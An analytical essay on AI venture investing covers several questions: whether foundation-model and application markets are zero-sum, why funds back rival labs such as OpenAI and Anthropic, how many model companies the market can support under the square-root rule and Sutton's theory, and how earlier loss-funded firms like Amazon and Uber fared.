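Casado's more extreme scenario depends on fundraising. Suppose a model company raises $3 billion while all the companies built on its model together raise $9 billion. If its rounds triple in size each time and theirs grow by half, two rounds later it raises $27 billion and they raise about $20 billion. It can then outspend all of them combined. Casado compared such a company to an expanding star.

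He had been much less worried about large competitors a few months earlier. In *Jack Altman & Martin Casado on the Future of VC* (2026), an interview a16z first posted in September 2025, he said founders call him in a panic every year when Amazon's cloud division announces new products, yet he could hardly think of a company the division had put out of business. A large company finds it hard to give each of its many products the salespeople, customer support and technical focus that an independent company has.

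He explains the change by arguing that engineering used to limit how many markets a rich company could enter, whereas a model company can simply train a better model. This is persuasive for products that depend almost entirely on the model. But a better model doesn't help much with sales, support or legal compliance, which were most of his reasons for not fearing Amazon.

Schmidt (2026) draws roughly the same boundary in *Avoiding Death on the Yellow Brick Road*. He is another investor at Andreessen Horowitz, and in the post he invites founders of application companies to contact him. He expects model companies to take markets such as writing, image creation and general office assistants, where a better model directly improves the product and users can easily correct mistakes. He thinks startups can hold markets where the work passes through many steps, old computer systems and human approvals.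 His examples include revising a contract against three years of a law firm's precedents.

The post includes advice from Prabhav Jain, who runs the sales-software company 11x. He estimates that about half of any real workflow is ordinary software, which model companies are no better at writing than anyone else. One of his examples is a rule against sending sales pitches to existing customers. The rule is harder to apply than it sounds because a customer may have dozens of subsidiaries, and the seller's records may list only the parent company.

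Schmidt also points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have announced large joint ventures to customize their models for businesses. He takes this as proof that a general tool is not enough. He is probably right, but the ventures also move the model companies into the kind of work he recommends to startups.

Foundation Capital's *There will be no god model* rejects the idea that one general model will take over all office work and every application with it. The firm, which invests in startups, wrote the post after reports that Anthropic would tell investors its potential market exceeded $30 trillion, which is close to the American economy's annual output of about $33 trillion. Foundation Capital replied that leads in model quality last only months, open-weight models are catching up, and prices are falling fast. Even a capable model runs into regulation, habit and the slow work of reorganizing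 a business.

It gives the example of Cursor, Claude Code and Replit, which sell coding products built around an editor, a command line and a cloud service respectively. Each reflects a different opinion about how programmers should work, and the same underlying model could support all three.

Foundation Capital makes a good case that no company will take everything, but a startup can fail even if none does. The copywriting companies lost their market to models far weaker than the "god model" of the title. An application investor has to judge whether a model company will want a particular market, and Schmidt's distinction is more useful for that than a general prediction about the application layer.

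### Whether rival model companies can succeed together

Wang argued on Latent Space that in a zero-sum market, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would be first in everything. Her counterexample was ElevenLabs, an AI voice company backed by Andreessen Horowitz. She said ElevenLabs still led its field even though many other audio models had appeared. She believes every domain has room for a specialist, and that a company that wins its domain can become very large very quickly.

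ElevenLabs shows that a specialist can succeed alongside much richer general companies, but not that several audio companies can succeed alongside each other. Its success might offer little reassurance to a fund that had backed another audio model.

Specialization has also worked better in some domains than others. On the same podcast, Casado recalled that several companies had tried to build models only for coding and that none had worked. He concluded that a good coding model has to be good at everything, because a programmer also asks it to search the web, explain regulations and talk through a design. One of the hosts disagreed in part, since he expected OpenAI to keep releasing separate versions for coding. In the September interview, Casado had said that voice and image models are different because they are smaller and cheaper to build and their output is a finished product.

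How many rivals can succeed depends largely on whether the market fragments or a few general models absorb everything, the two futures Casado describes. Buteau quotes a remark by Casado that favors fragmentation: models seldom keep an advantage because competitors can distill them by training new models on their answers. The other future requires general models to keep improving as companies spend three times as much on each one.

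Wang suggested to Latent Space that whether the market is zero-sum may depend on the task. Once a model is good enough at something, a better one adds little, and the profit goes to whoever installs the product and makes it useful. A company that sells such a product can do well even if only a few model companies survive.

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and of the venture firm Founders Fund, made the best-known argument that investors should want a monopoly. In his 2014 book *Zero to One*, he distinguishes the value a company creates from the share it keeps. U.S. airlines carried hundreds of millions of people in 2012 but made only 37 cents per passenger trip, on an average fare of $178. Google had less than a third of their revenue but kept 21% of it as profit. The airlines competed on nearly identical flights, while Google had no close competitor in search.

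Thiel doesn't think the economy is zero-sum. His ideal monopolist makes something new rather than taking existing sales from others. But if he is right, AI could be enormously useful while companies with interchangeable models earn as little as airlines. Even in the growing market Casado describes, an investor would still need to find a company that rivals can't easily copy. Casado seems to agree on that point, since Buteau also quotes him as saying that "it's worth paying up for the leader."

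Model companies do compete for at least one scarce resource: experienced researchers. Casado estimated in the September interview that perhaps 30 teams had ever trained a very large model, and he said competition for talent was far fiercer than competition for customers. When one company hires such a researcher, another has to do without. In February 2026 he told Latent Space that applicants to his investing team often had offers of about $10 million a year. Such pay benefits researchers, but it comes from investors' money.

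### From a larger market to an investor's return

Investors can lose money even if all the layers grow and several rivals succeed. Suppose AI products are worth $10 trillion to their users, counting all future years in today's money. Users pay $4 trillion for them, and the companies spend $3 trillion to develop and deliver them. The technology has created $7 trillion of value after costs. Users keep $6 trillion, and the companies are worth the remaining $1 trillion to their owners.

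If the companies are now together worth $1 trillion, investors who bought shares at valuations totaling $1.5 trillion have lost a third of their money. With a combined stake of 20%, they would have paid $300 billion for shares now worth $200 billion. At valuations totaling $500 billion, they would have doubled their money on the same companies. Dilution in later rounds would make either result worse.

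The $100 billion loss in this example is partly someone else's gain. If the investors bought existing shares, the employees and earlier investors who sold them received more than the shares turned out to be worth. If they bought new shares, the company spent the money on chips, salaries and perhaps cheap subscriptions. If the company's eventual worth is fixed, a higher price in a funding round moves wealth from the new investors to existing shareholders, so the negotiation over price is zero-sum even if the technology is positive-sum.

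The users' share may be much larger than in this example. Lauten and George cite a 2019 paper that estimated how much free internet services are worth to their users, with figures as high as $17,500 for search engines and $8,400 for email. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, has said on a16z's podcast that users will get close to 99% of AI's economic value. At that rate, companies worth $1 trillion would have to create about $99 trillion of value for everyone else.

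Andreessen also said that every time his firm passed on a promising company because of its price, it was probably a mistake. That is odd if companies keep only 1% of the value, because the price ought to matter a great deal when a small error in estimating that share can double or halve a company's estimated worth. His memory of past deals may also mislead him, because investors more readily remember the companies they turned down that later succeeded than those that failed.

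In the September interview, Casado gave a fuller argument for ignoring price. He said nobody knows how large these markets will become, so questions about market size and valuation make less sense than they used to, and an investor should concentrate on finding the best team. Comparing teams may be easier than forecasting a market, but the price is the one number in the calculation that the investor knows for certain, and it still determines how large the market has to become for the investment to pay off.

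Botha has argued the opposite about venture investing as a whole. According to SynopStream's summary of his All-In podcast interview, he thinks the $150 billion to $200 billion invested in American startups each year needs an impossible number of billion-dollar sales and public offerings to earn a reasonable return. He told TechCrunch that there had been about 380 such outcomes in 20 years, or 19 a year.

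Casado told Latent Space that limited partners want about three times their money back after fees. To triple $200 billion invested in a single year, investors who own half of each company when it is sold would need the companies to sell for a total of $1.2 trillion. Spread over 19 companies, that is about $63 billion each. American venture deals totaled $515.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and on the same assumptions those companies would need to sell for about $3.1 trillion.

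Those totals are less absurd than they were a few years ago, now that a single company like Anthropic can be worth around $1 trillion. They are also higher than necessary, because late investors usually accept lower returns. Even so, a few companies would have to produce most of the money, and investors who missed them would do badly however large the market became.

### Whether the stock of good deals is fixed

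Torenberg says Botha believes each year produces a fixed number of winners. Botha was more moderate when he spoke to TechCrunch, saying there were definitely more winners than 20 years earlier, but that more venture money doesn't produce more great companies. He thinks it spreads talented people across too many startups, so the best startups have trouble hiring. The number of American venture firms has grown from about 1,000 to 3,000 since he joined Sequoia. Excluding the top 20 or so firms, he said, the industry has done worse than an index fund.

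Torenberg disagrees about how many good companies exist but describes the competition to invest in them as an "all-out war." He writes that investors once chose startups like dishes passing on a conveyor belt at a sushi restaurant, but that a firm's ability to win a deal may now matter more than its ability to pick one. He expects the best founders and the best returns to concentrate at a few firms. On this account, the number of good deals grows, but firms still compete for each one, and most of those competing fail to get it.

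He also concedes that less competition might be good for any individual fund, but argues that more venture capital is better for founders and the world. This is a reasonable defense of large funds from a founder's point of view. For limited partners, the drawback is that competition shifts part of the investors' return to founders, unless a firm can win deals without paying more. Torenberg believes the best firms can, because founders also value their help with hiring, sales and introductions.

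Investors create some of the scarcity themselves. Casado told Latent Space that good companies selling databases or monitoring software struggle to get attention because investors want revenue to go from nothing to $100 million in a year. He thinks a company growing fivefold in a very large market would be an excellent investment by any normal standard. If he is right, a fund willing to look at less fashionable companies can find good deals without taking them from other investors.

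### Funds that own rival companies

Many funds now invest in rival companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026) reports that at least 95 investors own shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI, by PitchBook's count. OpenAI has about 230 investors, so roughly two in five of them have also backed its main competitor. Investors in both companies include Sequoia, Coatue, Altimeter and Thiel's Founders Fund. Some of the 95 bought their shares from employees or earlier investors rather than in a funding round.

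Venture firms used to consider backing rival companies a conflict of interest. A firm would buy a large stake in one company in a new field, join its board and help it beat the others. Accel owned 11.4% of Facebook when it went public, and Benchmark owned 11% of Uber. In February 2026, Sequoia and Altimeter, which had already backed OpenAI, were about to join Anthropic's latest funding round. That month, Bloomberg's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) linked the change to how much capital OpenAI and Anthropic needed.

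Before they went public, Facebook raised $2.4 billion and Uber about $20 billion. Anthropic had raised more than $130 billion from about 300 investors by September 2026. When a company raises that much, there is room for many funds, so one fund's investment is less likely to keep another out. Menlo Ventures had to create a separate $750 million vehicle in 2024, with money from many smaller investors, to put more into Anthropic.

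Fear of missing the winner also played a part. More than 20 venture firms had turned Anthropic down early on, according to Anjney Midha, one of its investors. Karan Mehandru of Madrona said that few large funds want to say they missed both companies.

In *More VC Firms Are Investing in AI Rivals*, Mascarenhas compared investing in rival companies to buying an index fund. If a venture fund owns 1% of each of two rivals that will together be worth $2 trillion, its shares will be worth $20 billion whether the companies split the market evenly or one takes all of it. The rivalry can therefore be zero-sum for the companies without affecting the value of the fund's shares. The fund would still lose money if it had paid $25 billion for those shares, and they would be worth less if the companies wasted money taking customers from each other.

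A fund that invests in both rivals gives up part of its potential gain. If it puts $100 million into each, and one returns ten times the money while the other fails, the fund gets back five times its total investment. It would have gotten back ten times if it had put all $200 million into the winner. TBPN Digest (2025) counted at least four rival model companies in each of the portfolios of Sequoia, Lightspeed and Dragoneer. It suggests that funds may accept a smaller potential gain because they think the models are becoming interchangeable, or because they can't tell so early which company will win.

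The main danger for the companies is that an investor will pass confidential information to a competitor. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sequoia Capital is Reportedly Joining Anthropic’s Latest Funding Round* cites sworn testimony by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that OpenAI did not generally forbid its investors to back rivals. He said investors with continuing access to OpenAI's confidential information would lose that access if they made a non-passive investment in a competitor. Sound Ventures, one of the first firms to invest in both companies, asked Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for permission first.

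A fund with a 1% stake and no board seat may lose little by this, but for an investor that expects to sit on the board and advise the founders, choosing one company can still rule out its rivals. Casado said in the September interview that "the only sin is picking the wrong company" in a given space, because the conflict then keeps the investor from backing the winner. A few weeks earlier, he had called zero-sum thinking the only sin. The two remarks are compatible, since many kinds of AI company can succeed while an early investor in each kind has to choose one, but they lead to very different behavior. An investor who worries about picking the wrong company will often wait until the leader is clear and pay more to invest in it.

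To handle conflicts, Casado lets each founder name one "mortal enemy," a rule he borrowed from his colleague Chris Dixon. When he considers investing in a company that looks similar to one he already backs, he asks the existing founder whether it is the enemy. If it is, his firm won't invest and will help the founder compete with that company. The founder can't name a second enemy or keep changing the choice. This gives founders some protection without letting them veto every investment in a neighboring market, but it also implies that most companies have at least one rival whose success would be a loss for them.

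The rule can't prevent all conflicts. Two companies that a firm has already invested in may become competitors when one of them changes its product, and Casado thinks investors can do nothing about that. Founders also get angry when a partner at the firm persuades a job candidate to join another company in its portfolio, even one in an unrelated business.

Casado finds the hardest cases involve older companies in his firm's portfolio that want to add AI. The founder objects when the firm considers investing in a new AI startup in the same field, even though the older company may not have started the work and, in Casado's view, has very little chance of competing. The firm had so far sided with its existing companies. If he is right about their chances, siding with them gives the founder a little protection, but the startup has to find another investor and the firm's limited partners miss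 the better investment.

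## How many foundation-model companies the market can support

A fund that owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI can still lose money if customers' spending never covers the two companies' costs. Many other developers are competing for that spending. The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. How many can last depends on how much customers spend, what it costs to keep a model competitive, and how hard the companies compete on price.

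### The square-root rule

Economists have a simple rule for the number of companies a market can hold. It assumes that all companies sell the same product, pay the same fixed cost and decide how much to sell rather than what price to charge. Customers spend the same total whatever the price, and newcomers keep entering as long as they can cover the fixed cost. Then:

Number of companies = √(annual spending ÷ one company's annual fixed cost)

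*The Biotechnology Sector* (Sheldon, 2008) derives the rule from each company's profit. With N companies, each collects 1/N of total spending. Competition lowers the price as N rises, so each company keeps only 1/N of its revenue after the direct cost of production. Its gross profit is therefore total spending divided by N². Companies stop entering when one more would push that profit below the fixed cost.

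| Annual spending | Fixed cost per company | Companies | Gross profit of each | Gross profit of each with one more company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $20 billion | 3 | $22.2 billion | $12.5 billion |
| $800 billion | $20 billion | 6 | $22.2 billion | $16.3 billion |
| $800 billion | $80 billion | 3 | $88.9 billion | $50 billion |

Customer spending has to quadruple for the number of companies to double, because new companies lower prices as well as taking customers. If each company's fixed cost also quadruples, the market can support no more companies than before.

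A rough calculation with 2026 figures gives a similar answer. Anthropic and OpenAI had combined run-rate revenue of at least $105 billion in September. In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent money on compute for purposes other than serving customers at an annual rate of about $13 billion. Dividing the revenue by this fixed cost and taking the square root gives about 2.8. Including Google's sales would raise the number, and including researchers' salaries in the fixed cost would lower it.

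Under the rule, three companies would each keep a third of their revenue after the cost of serving customers, but Anthropic kept 85%, or 75% to 79% after partner fees. Something besides the small number of competitors must be holding prices up, such as differences between the models or a shortage of chips.

### Identical products, different products and free ones

If companies with identical products compete on price, the market can support only one. Two rivals would undercut each other until the price just covered the cost of serving customers, leaving nothing to pay for training. A second company that expected this would not enter.

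In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) thought the leading labs were close to that kind of price war in November 2024, when many observers believed their prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Yet four labs were competing at the top, because investors and parent companies were paying the fixed costs and keeping more labs in business than customers alone would have supported.

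The market can support more companies if customers see real differences between their models. Suppose each company could keep a 75% gross margin however many rivals it had. Customer spending of $105 billion would produce about $79 billion of gross profit, enough for six companies with fixed costs of $13 billion each.

Open-weight models tend to increase the total number of model companies but reduce the number at the frontier, where models are most capable. Suppose cheaper models that are six months behind the frontier take 40% of the spending in the table's $200 billion market. The remaining $120 billion supports two frontier companies instead of three. If a follower's fixed cost is $1 billion, the other $80 billion supports eight followers. The market now has ten companies, but the increase doesn't help investors in the third frontier company.

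This example probably overstates the followers' revenue. Because anyone can run an open-weight model, much of the revenue goes to the companies that host it rather than to its developer. Korinek and Vipra give two reasons why Meta still gave away its Llama models. Meta makes its money from advertising, so free models did not undercut its main business, and its first Llama model was so far behind the frontier that giving it away was the only way to matter in the market. The number of open-weight developers depends on how many sponsors have a reason to fund them other than revenue from the models, which the square-root rule leaves out.

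### Why a larger market may not hold more companies

The rule also treats the fixed cost as given. John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* examines what happens when companies can choose to spend more to attract customers. If every company needs the same factory, a larger market has room for more companies. But if research or advertising makes a product more attractive, a larger market increases the reward for outspending rivals. Fixed costs then rise as the market grows, and the number of companies may stay the same or fall.

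*Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare* (Ford and Stern, 2011) gives a numerical example of Sutton's theory. At first, companies sell a basic product and their number follows the square-root rule. Once the market is large enough for about three companies, they start spending to improve quality. If the market then grows tenfold, their equations imply that quality roughly triples and the price rises by about 10%, while the number of companies falls from 3.2 to 2.7. With a constant fixed cost, the same growth would have made room for ten companies.

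Ford and Stern conclude that customers still gain, because quality improves much more than the price rises. They chose the numbers for illustration, so their example doesn't imply that AI will settle at three companies. Sutton's theory gives only a minimum level of concentration, and a market can end up more concentrated than that.

Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, compared many markets and confirmed most of Sutton's predictions. Markets were least concentrated where companies had little choice about their fixed costs. In those markets, the minimum level of concentration also fell faster as the market grew.

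Foundation models resemble Sutton's second kind of market, since labs choose their training budgets and customers notice the results. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier AI systems grew by a factor of about 3.1 a year over 15 years. At that rate, a lab with a fixed cost of $20 billion this year would have to spend about $62 billion next year, and customers' total spending on models would have to roughly triple to support the same number of labs.

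Revenue at the leading labs has recently grown quickly. Anthropic's quarterly revenue, for example, grew 3.6-fold between the first and third quarters of 2026. If revenue growth slows before growth in training spending does, some labs will have to spend less or leave the market.

The race would also ease if customers stopped noticing improvements, as Wang thinks they already have for some tasks. This would hurt a lab that depends on each new model to raise its next round. But fixed costs could then level off, and a growing market would have room for more companies.

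### The case for natural monopoly and the case against it

Vipra and Korinek argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (September 2023) that the market for the most capable models tended toward natural monopoly, in which one company can serve the market more cheaply than several. Training GPT-4 had cost an estimated $100 million or more, while each answer cost very little. The same model could plan a holiday and check computer code, so a company could spread the training cost over many industries. Chips and experienced researchers were also scarce. They expected one or a few companies to offer the most capable models, with intense competition among companies offering less capable ones.

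By the paper's revision 14 months later, 16 labs had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on LMSYS, a leaderboard that rates models by which of two answers people prefer, not by a fixed test. The ratings implied that users would prefer OpenAI's best model to Google's about 55% of the time, to Anthropic's, which ranked fourth, about 58%, and to the original GPT-4 about 71%. The leading labs' best models were rated closer to one another than to the original GPT-4 from the previous year.

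xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023, had reached the top three within 17 months. Korinek and Vipra took this as evidence that anyone willing to spend enough could challenge the leaders. They still thought that rising fixed costs might concentrate the market later, so they changed their description of the market more than their theory.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, also reject the theory. They argue that the cost of building the best model does not keep rivals out, because a rival can do well with a slightly older one. Each gain in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, while better training methods keep making existing capabilities cheaper to reproduce. A follower can therefore match the leading model about six months later at a fraction of the cost.

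They also doubt that the company with the most users will get an unbeatable supply of training data. Labs now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and learns from its successful attempts. This requires good practice environments more than users' conversations. The argument may be weaker for coding tools, because their makers can learn a lot from which suggestions programmers keep.

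Goldstein and Salib make a good case that no company will monopolize AI models in general, but their argument is less encouraging for investors in a new frontier lab. A lab that spends $3 billion to train a model and keeps 75% of its revenue after the cost of serving customers needs $4 billion in sales to recover the training cost. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace, that would take about three weeks. A newcomer with $1 billion of annual sales would need four years, and a follower would match its model long before then. Fast followers may therefore limit the frontier to a few companies with very large sales, which is close to what Vipra and Korinek predicted in 2023.

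Low prices don't prove that a market has room for more companies. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a market in which an established developer publicly commits to a price for a set period, and a rival then decides whether to pay the cost of entering. The developer can set a low price to keep the rival out, but it charges a high one if the rival would stay out anyway. A price cut may therefore mean that a leader is protecting its position.

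### Shares of spending and shares of use

OpenAI's models dominated the early market. Korinek and Vipra report that OpenAI's products accounted for 39% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023, and Microsoft's, which ran on OpenAI's models, for another 30%. Later surveys of business customers show OpenAI's lead shrinking, though their estimates of how much differ.

| Survey | What it measured | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
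|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, 2023 | Enterprise market share | 50% | 12% | Not given here |
| Menlo Ventures, 2024 | Enterprise market share | 34% | 24% | Not given here |
| Menlo Ventures, mid-2025 | Enterprise usage | 25% | 32% | 20% |
| a16z, late 2025 | Spending by large companies | 56% | Not given here | Not given here |
| a16z, forecast for 2026 | Spending by large companies | 53% | 18% | 18% |

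The earlier figures come from Menlo's 2024 report, as quoted by Willison (2024). Menlo Ventures (2025) is a venture firm that has invested heavily in Anthropic. Its mid-2025 survey covered 150 technical decision-makers at companies building AI products, according to TechBriefly's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market* (2025).

a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* found that OpenAI still received most of the spending. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* says the respondents were 100 chief information officers at companies on Forbes' Global 2000 list. Large companies that bought early often started with OpenAI, whereas Menlo's group included startups, which can change suppliers more easily. The two surveys could both be accurate for the companies they covered.

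The officers' forecast for 2026 was a poor guide to the whole market. By September, Anthropic was well ahead of OpenAI in run-rate revenue. OpenAI's figure includes many consumer subscriptions to ChatGPT, so Anthropic's lead among businesses was probably larger. Anthropic had ranked fourth for quality in November 2024, less than two years earlier, so an early lead in this market can be lost.

Many customers also buy from more than one supplier. a16z cites data from the research company Yipit on about 1,000 medium-sized and large companies, of which around 85% used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic, so at least about 40% used both. This helps several labs survive, because a customer can add a supplier without dropping the old one. Customers who use several suppliers can also move work between them more easily later.

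Among customers who told Menlo why they changed models in 2024, 46% cited security and safety, 44% price, 42% performance and 41% new capabilities. If companies choose models for such different reasons, a lab can keep some customers without having the cheapest or best model.

### Pressure from Chinese open-weight models

Chinese models had almost no share of Western business use in the surveys from 2025. Menlo put DeepSeek's share at 1%. 42neurons' *Enterprise LLM API market share by usage (leading providers)* reported 12% for all open models and 1% for Chinese ones.

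Open-weight models look far more important on the routing service OpenRouter. Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026) found in August that Tencent's Hy3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash had processed the most tokens on OpenRouter over the preceding 30 days, and that MiniMax-M3 had processed nearly as many as Claude Opus 4.7. Tunguz found that open-weight models accounted for 69.1% of the tokens he could assign to a named open or closed model.

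That percentage is weak evidence about the whole market. Nagle and Yue (2025) estimated in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* that OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market for running language models. Heavybit's *The Base Layer Will Be Open* points out that OpenRouter's data excludes the much larger number of tokens that labs process in their own products, such as ChatGPT and Claude Code. OpenRouter's users also tend to be the developers most interested in comparing prices.

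Some companies have switched completely. Tunguz quotes Lindy, which makes AI assistants, as saying it moved all of its traffic from Anthropic to DeepSeek V4. Lindy expected to save millions of dollars and reported better results on many of its main tasks. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase now sends suitable requests to cheaper models, which has in some cases kept its costs roughly flat while its token use grew rapidly. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes other technology companies that have reduced their AI bills through methods including open models and monthly limits for each programmer.

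Customers still spend most of their money on closed models. In usage data that the software vendor Datasaur examined, Anthropic accounted for 65.1% of spending and 30% of tokens, while open-weight models accounted for nearly 9% of spending and a quarter of tokens. Anthropic earned about six times as much per token as open-weight models did. Casado's forecast that the large labs will have 80% of spending and 40% of tokens implies almost exactly the same premium, though this may be a coincidence.

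### Prices fall faster than leads last

The OECD estimates that the price of using language models, adjusted for their quality, fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or by about half each year. Epoch AI and a16z estimated much steeper declines of tenfold a year, probably because they track the price of reaching a fixed level of capability, while many customers keep moving to better and more expensive models.

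Tunguz and the OECD point out that customers' bills can still rise, because the smartest models are getting more expensive and AI agents use more tokens per task. Higher bills help the labs make up for price cuts, but they also give customers a stronger reason to look for a cheaper model.

GPT-4 led in quality for nine or ten months, but leads are now shorter. The OECD finds that a model usually spends only a few months among those offering the best quality for their price. Eight developers had such a model in 2026, up from two about three years earlier. The eight included large technology companies and specialized AI labs, and almost all were in the United States or China.

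Open models trail closed ones by a similar gap. Activant Capital found that GLM 5.2, the leading open model in August 2026, scored roughly as well as GPT-5.2 had about six months before. Goldstein and Salib also put the gap at six months.

A six-month lead can still be valuable if customers stay after it ends, as Anthropic's third quarter suggests many do. The number of companies the market can support depends more on how long customers won during a lead stay than on how long a company leads a leaderboard.

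### Who entered and who left

Several companies entered the market after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and others left it through deals that don't look like ordinary failure. In 2024, Microsoft, Amazon and Google hired key people from three model startups and licensed the startups' technology. Korinek and Vipra call such deals "acquisitions-by-proxy."

| Company | Position when it entered or raised money | What happened next |
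|---|---|---|
| xAI | Founded in March 2023 | Had the third-ranked model by November 2024 |
| DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, Tencent | Chinese developers of open-weight models | Among the most used or highest-ranked open models in August 2026 |
| Inflection AI | Had backing from Microsoft and Nvidia | Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff in March 2024 |
| Adept | A small AI startup | Made a similar deal with Amazon in 2024 |
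| Character.AI | Had a popular chat product | Licensed its technology to Google in August 2024, when its founder returned there |
| World Labs | Raised money to build 3D models | Agreed in September 2026 to sell itself to AMD |
| Thinking Machines | Raised money before it had a product | Launched Tinker, a tool for customizing models, and lost some of its founders |
| Safe Superintelligence | Still had no product in July 2026 | Received an investment from Nvidia and planned to increase its compute tenfold |
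| Advanced Machine Intelligence | Less than three months old | Raised $1.03 billion in its seed round |
| Discovery Loop | Three months after its launch | Raised $1.2 billion |

The three deals in 2024 moved experienced people to companies that already had plenty of chips. This is consistent with Korinek and Vipra's argument that researchers want to work where they can train the largest models. A lab that falls behind in compute may lose its staff before it runs out of money.

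The newest labs have raised sums that are enormous for startups but small for frontier companies. If staying at the frontier costs $20 billion a year, the $1.2 billion Discovery Loop raised would last about three weeks. Labs like this must either find a much cheaper way to make progress or raise far more money later. They add to the number of model companies today, but their funding is weak evidence that customers will support all of them.

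### Why voice specialists lasted and coding specialists did not

The square-root rule helps explain why ElevenLabs remained a leader in AI voices while companies that tried to build models only for coding disappeared. Suppose customers spend $4 billion a year on AI voices, and a competitive voice model costs $200 million a year to maintain. Under the rule, the market has room for four specialists. A general lab can enter too, but its large training budget may not help it much.

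Now suppose customers spend $50 billion a year on AI coding, but a good coding model has to be almost as capable as a general one and costs $20 billion a year. Under the rule, the market can support only one company. A general lab also sells the same model to lawyers, banks and consumers, so it doesn't need coding customers to cover the whole cost. Vipra and Korinek call this an economy of scope, and it is a serious problem for a specialist whose product needs general intelligence.

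Casado's experience with coding models supports this explanation. He told Latent Space in February 2026 that OpenAI's Codex was better than Claude Opus 4.5 at finding the hardest bugs. But he valued Opus for talking through a complicated design because it had a better "bedside manner." He now thinks this quality may matter to some degree in every task. If he is right, the best general model will have an advantage even in fields that look narrow.

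Heavybit takes the opposite view, at least for application companies. It argues that Cursor needs a model that can edit and reason about code quickly and cheaply, and doesn't need one that is good at physics and biology. The two views are easier to reconcile if the specialist starts with an open-weight model, because someone else has already paid for the general intelligence and the specialist pays only for extra training. Harvey did this when it built its legal model on Kimi K3.

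A specialist of this kind depends on other developers continuing to release good models for free. Its fixed cost is low partly because another company's investors, advertisers or cloud customers pay most of the cost of developing the model it builds on. If Chinese developers stopped releasing their models, the specialist could keep using the last version but would fall behind as closed models improved.

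### Three forecasts

One forecast is that foundation models will become an oligopoly like cloud computing, where the three largest providers had 74% of the global market in 2023, according to the OECD. Casado discussed this possibility with 20VC in July 2025. A few companies would keep most of the revenue because no others could afford the same infrastructure, even though customers could in principle switch providers.

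The limited supply of advanced chips is the best near-term argument for this outcome. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* reports that AI processors used 9% of the output of TSMC's N3, one of the most advanced chipmaking processes, in 2025, and are projected to use 60% in 2026 and 90% in 2027. Nvidia and the largest cloud companies have multi-year contracts for that capacity, so a new lab may be unable to buy enough compute even if it can raise the money.

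Another forecast is a market of many specialists built on open models. Heavybit expects application companies to move from models hosted by frontier labs to their own systems. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that open competition will push prices down to the cost of running a model while the labs' fixed costs remain enormous. If that happens, the square-root rule greatly overestimates how many companies the market can support, because no company could pay for frontier training from model sales alone.

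Normal Tech's *Up the Stack* predicts similar pressure on prices but argues that the labs can survive it by earning their lasting profits from products and services built on the models. There might then be three or four leading labs, none of which makes much money from supplying models. Investors would have to judge them partly as application companies, looking at the margins and churn of their applications.

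Casado's forecast combines features of the other two, with an oligopoly in revenue and a fragmented market in use. In the interview that The AI Corner summarized, he based his forecast that the large labs would get 80% of spending on the share that large incumbents have kept in the past. He didn't say how many labs would split that 80%, which matters to investors in the fourth- or fifth-largest lab.

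Several measurements would help to tell these futures apart. The table gives rough expectations rather than exact limits.

| Measurement | Cloud-like oligopoly | Many specialists on open models | Casado's split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest labs' share of spending | About three-quarters, divided among three or four labs | Well below half | About 80% |
| Largest labs' share of tokens | Most | A minority | About 40% |
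| Their price per token once chips are plentiful | Somewhat above rivals' | Close to rivals' | About six times rivals' |
| Cost of staying competitive | Rises with the market | Low for specialists that start with open models | Rises for the hardest tasks |

Token figures would have to include the labs' own applications and the open models that companies run on their own machines, which OpenRouter cannot count. Spending figures would need to treat sales through cloud partners the same way for every lab, so that a change in accounting isn't mistaken for a change in market share.

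The large labs' price premium will be most informative once chips are no longer scarce. If the premium then disappears while the cost of building a competitive model keeps rising, model sales may not support even three frontier companies.

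## What investors have earned by funding losses for market position

Investors have funded large losses for market position before, at companies that sold books online, arranged taxi rides, rented out offices or laid fiber-optic cable. Some made fortunes and others lost their entire investment, sometimes on the same company.

### Amazon and Uber

Amazon lost about $3 billion before its first full-year profit in 2003. Before adjusting for inflation, that is less than a third of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon's losses paid for warehouses, software and low prices that brought customers back. Its very profitable cloud business didn't launch until 2006, so hardly anyone who bought shares in the 1990s could have forecast it.

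Kleiner Perkins, a venture firm, paid $8 million for about 13% of Amazon in 1996. Amazon went public the next year at $18 a share, or $1.50 after adjusting for the share splits that soon followed. On that basis, the shares closed at about $107 in December 1999 and about $6 in September 2001. At that low, people who had bought in the offering still had four times their money. Those who had bought at the peak were right about the company, but they had lost 94% and did not break even until 2009.

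Amazon was also lucky to sell €690 million of convertible bonds in February 2000, weeks before technology shares collapsed. It lost $1.4 billion that year and might not have found lenders a few months later.

Uber's operating losses were much larger, at about $29 billion from 2016 through 2022, and it made its first annual operating profit in 2023. Discounts for riders and bonuses for drivers helped make it the largest ride-hailing company in the United States. Similar spending failed in China and Southeast Asia, where Uber sold its operations to its rivals Didi and Grab for shares in them.

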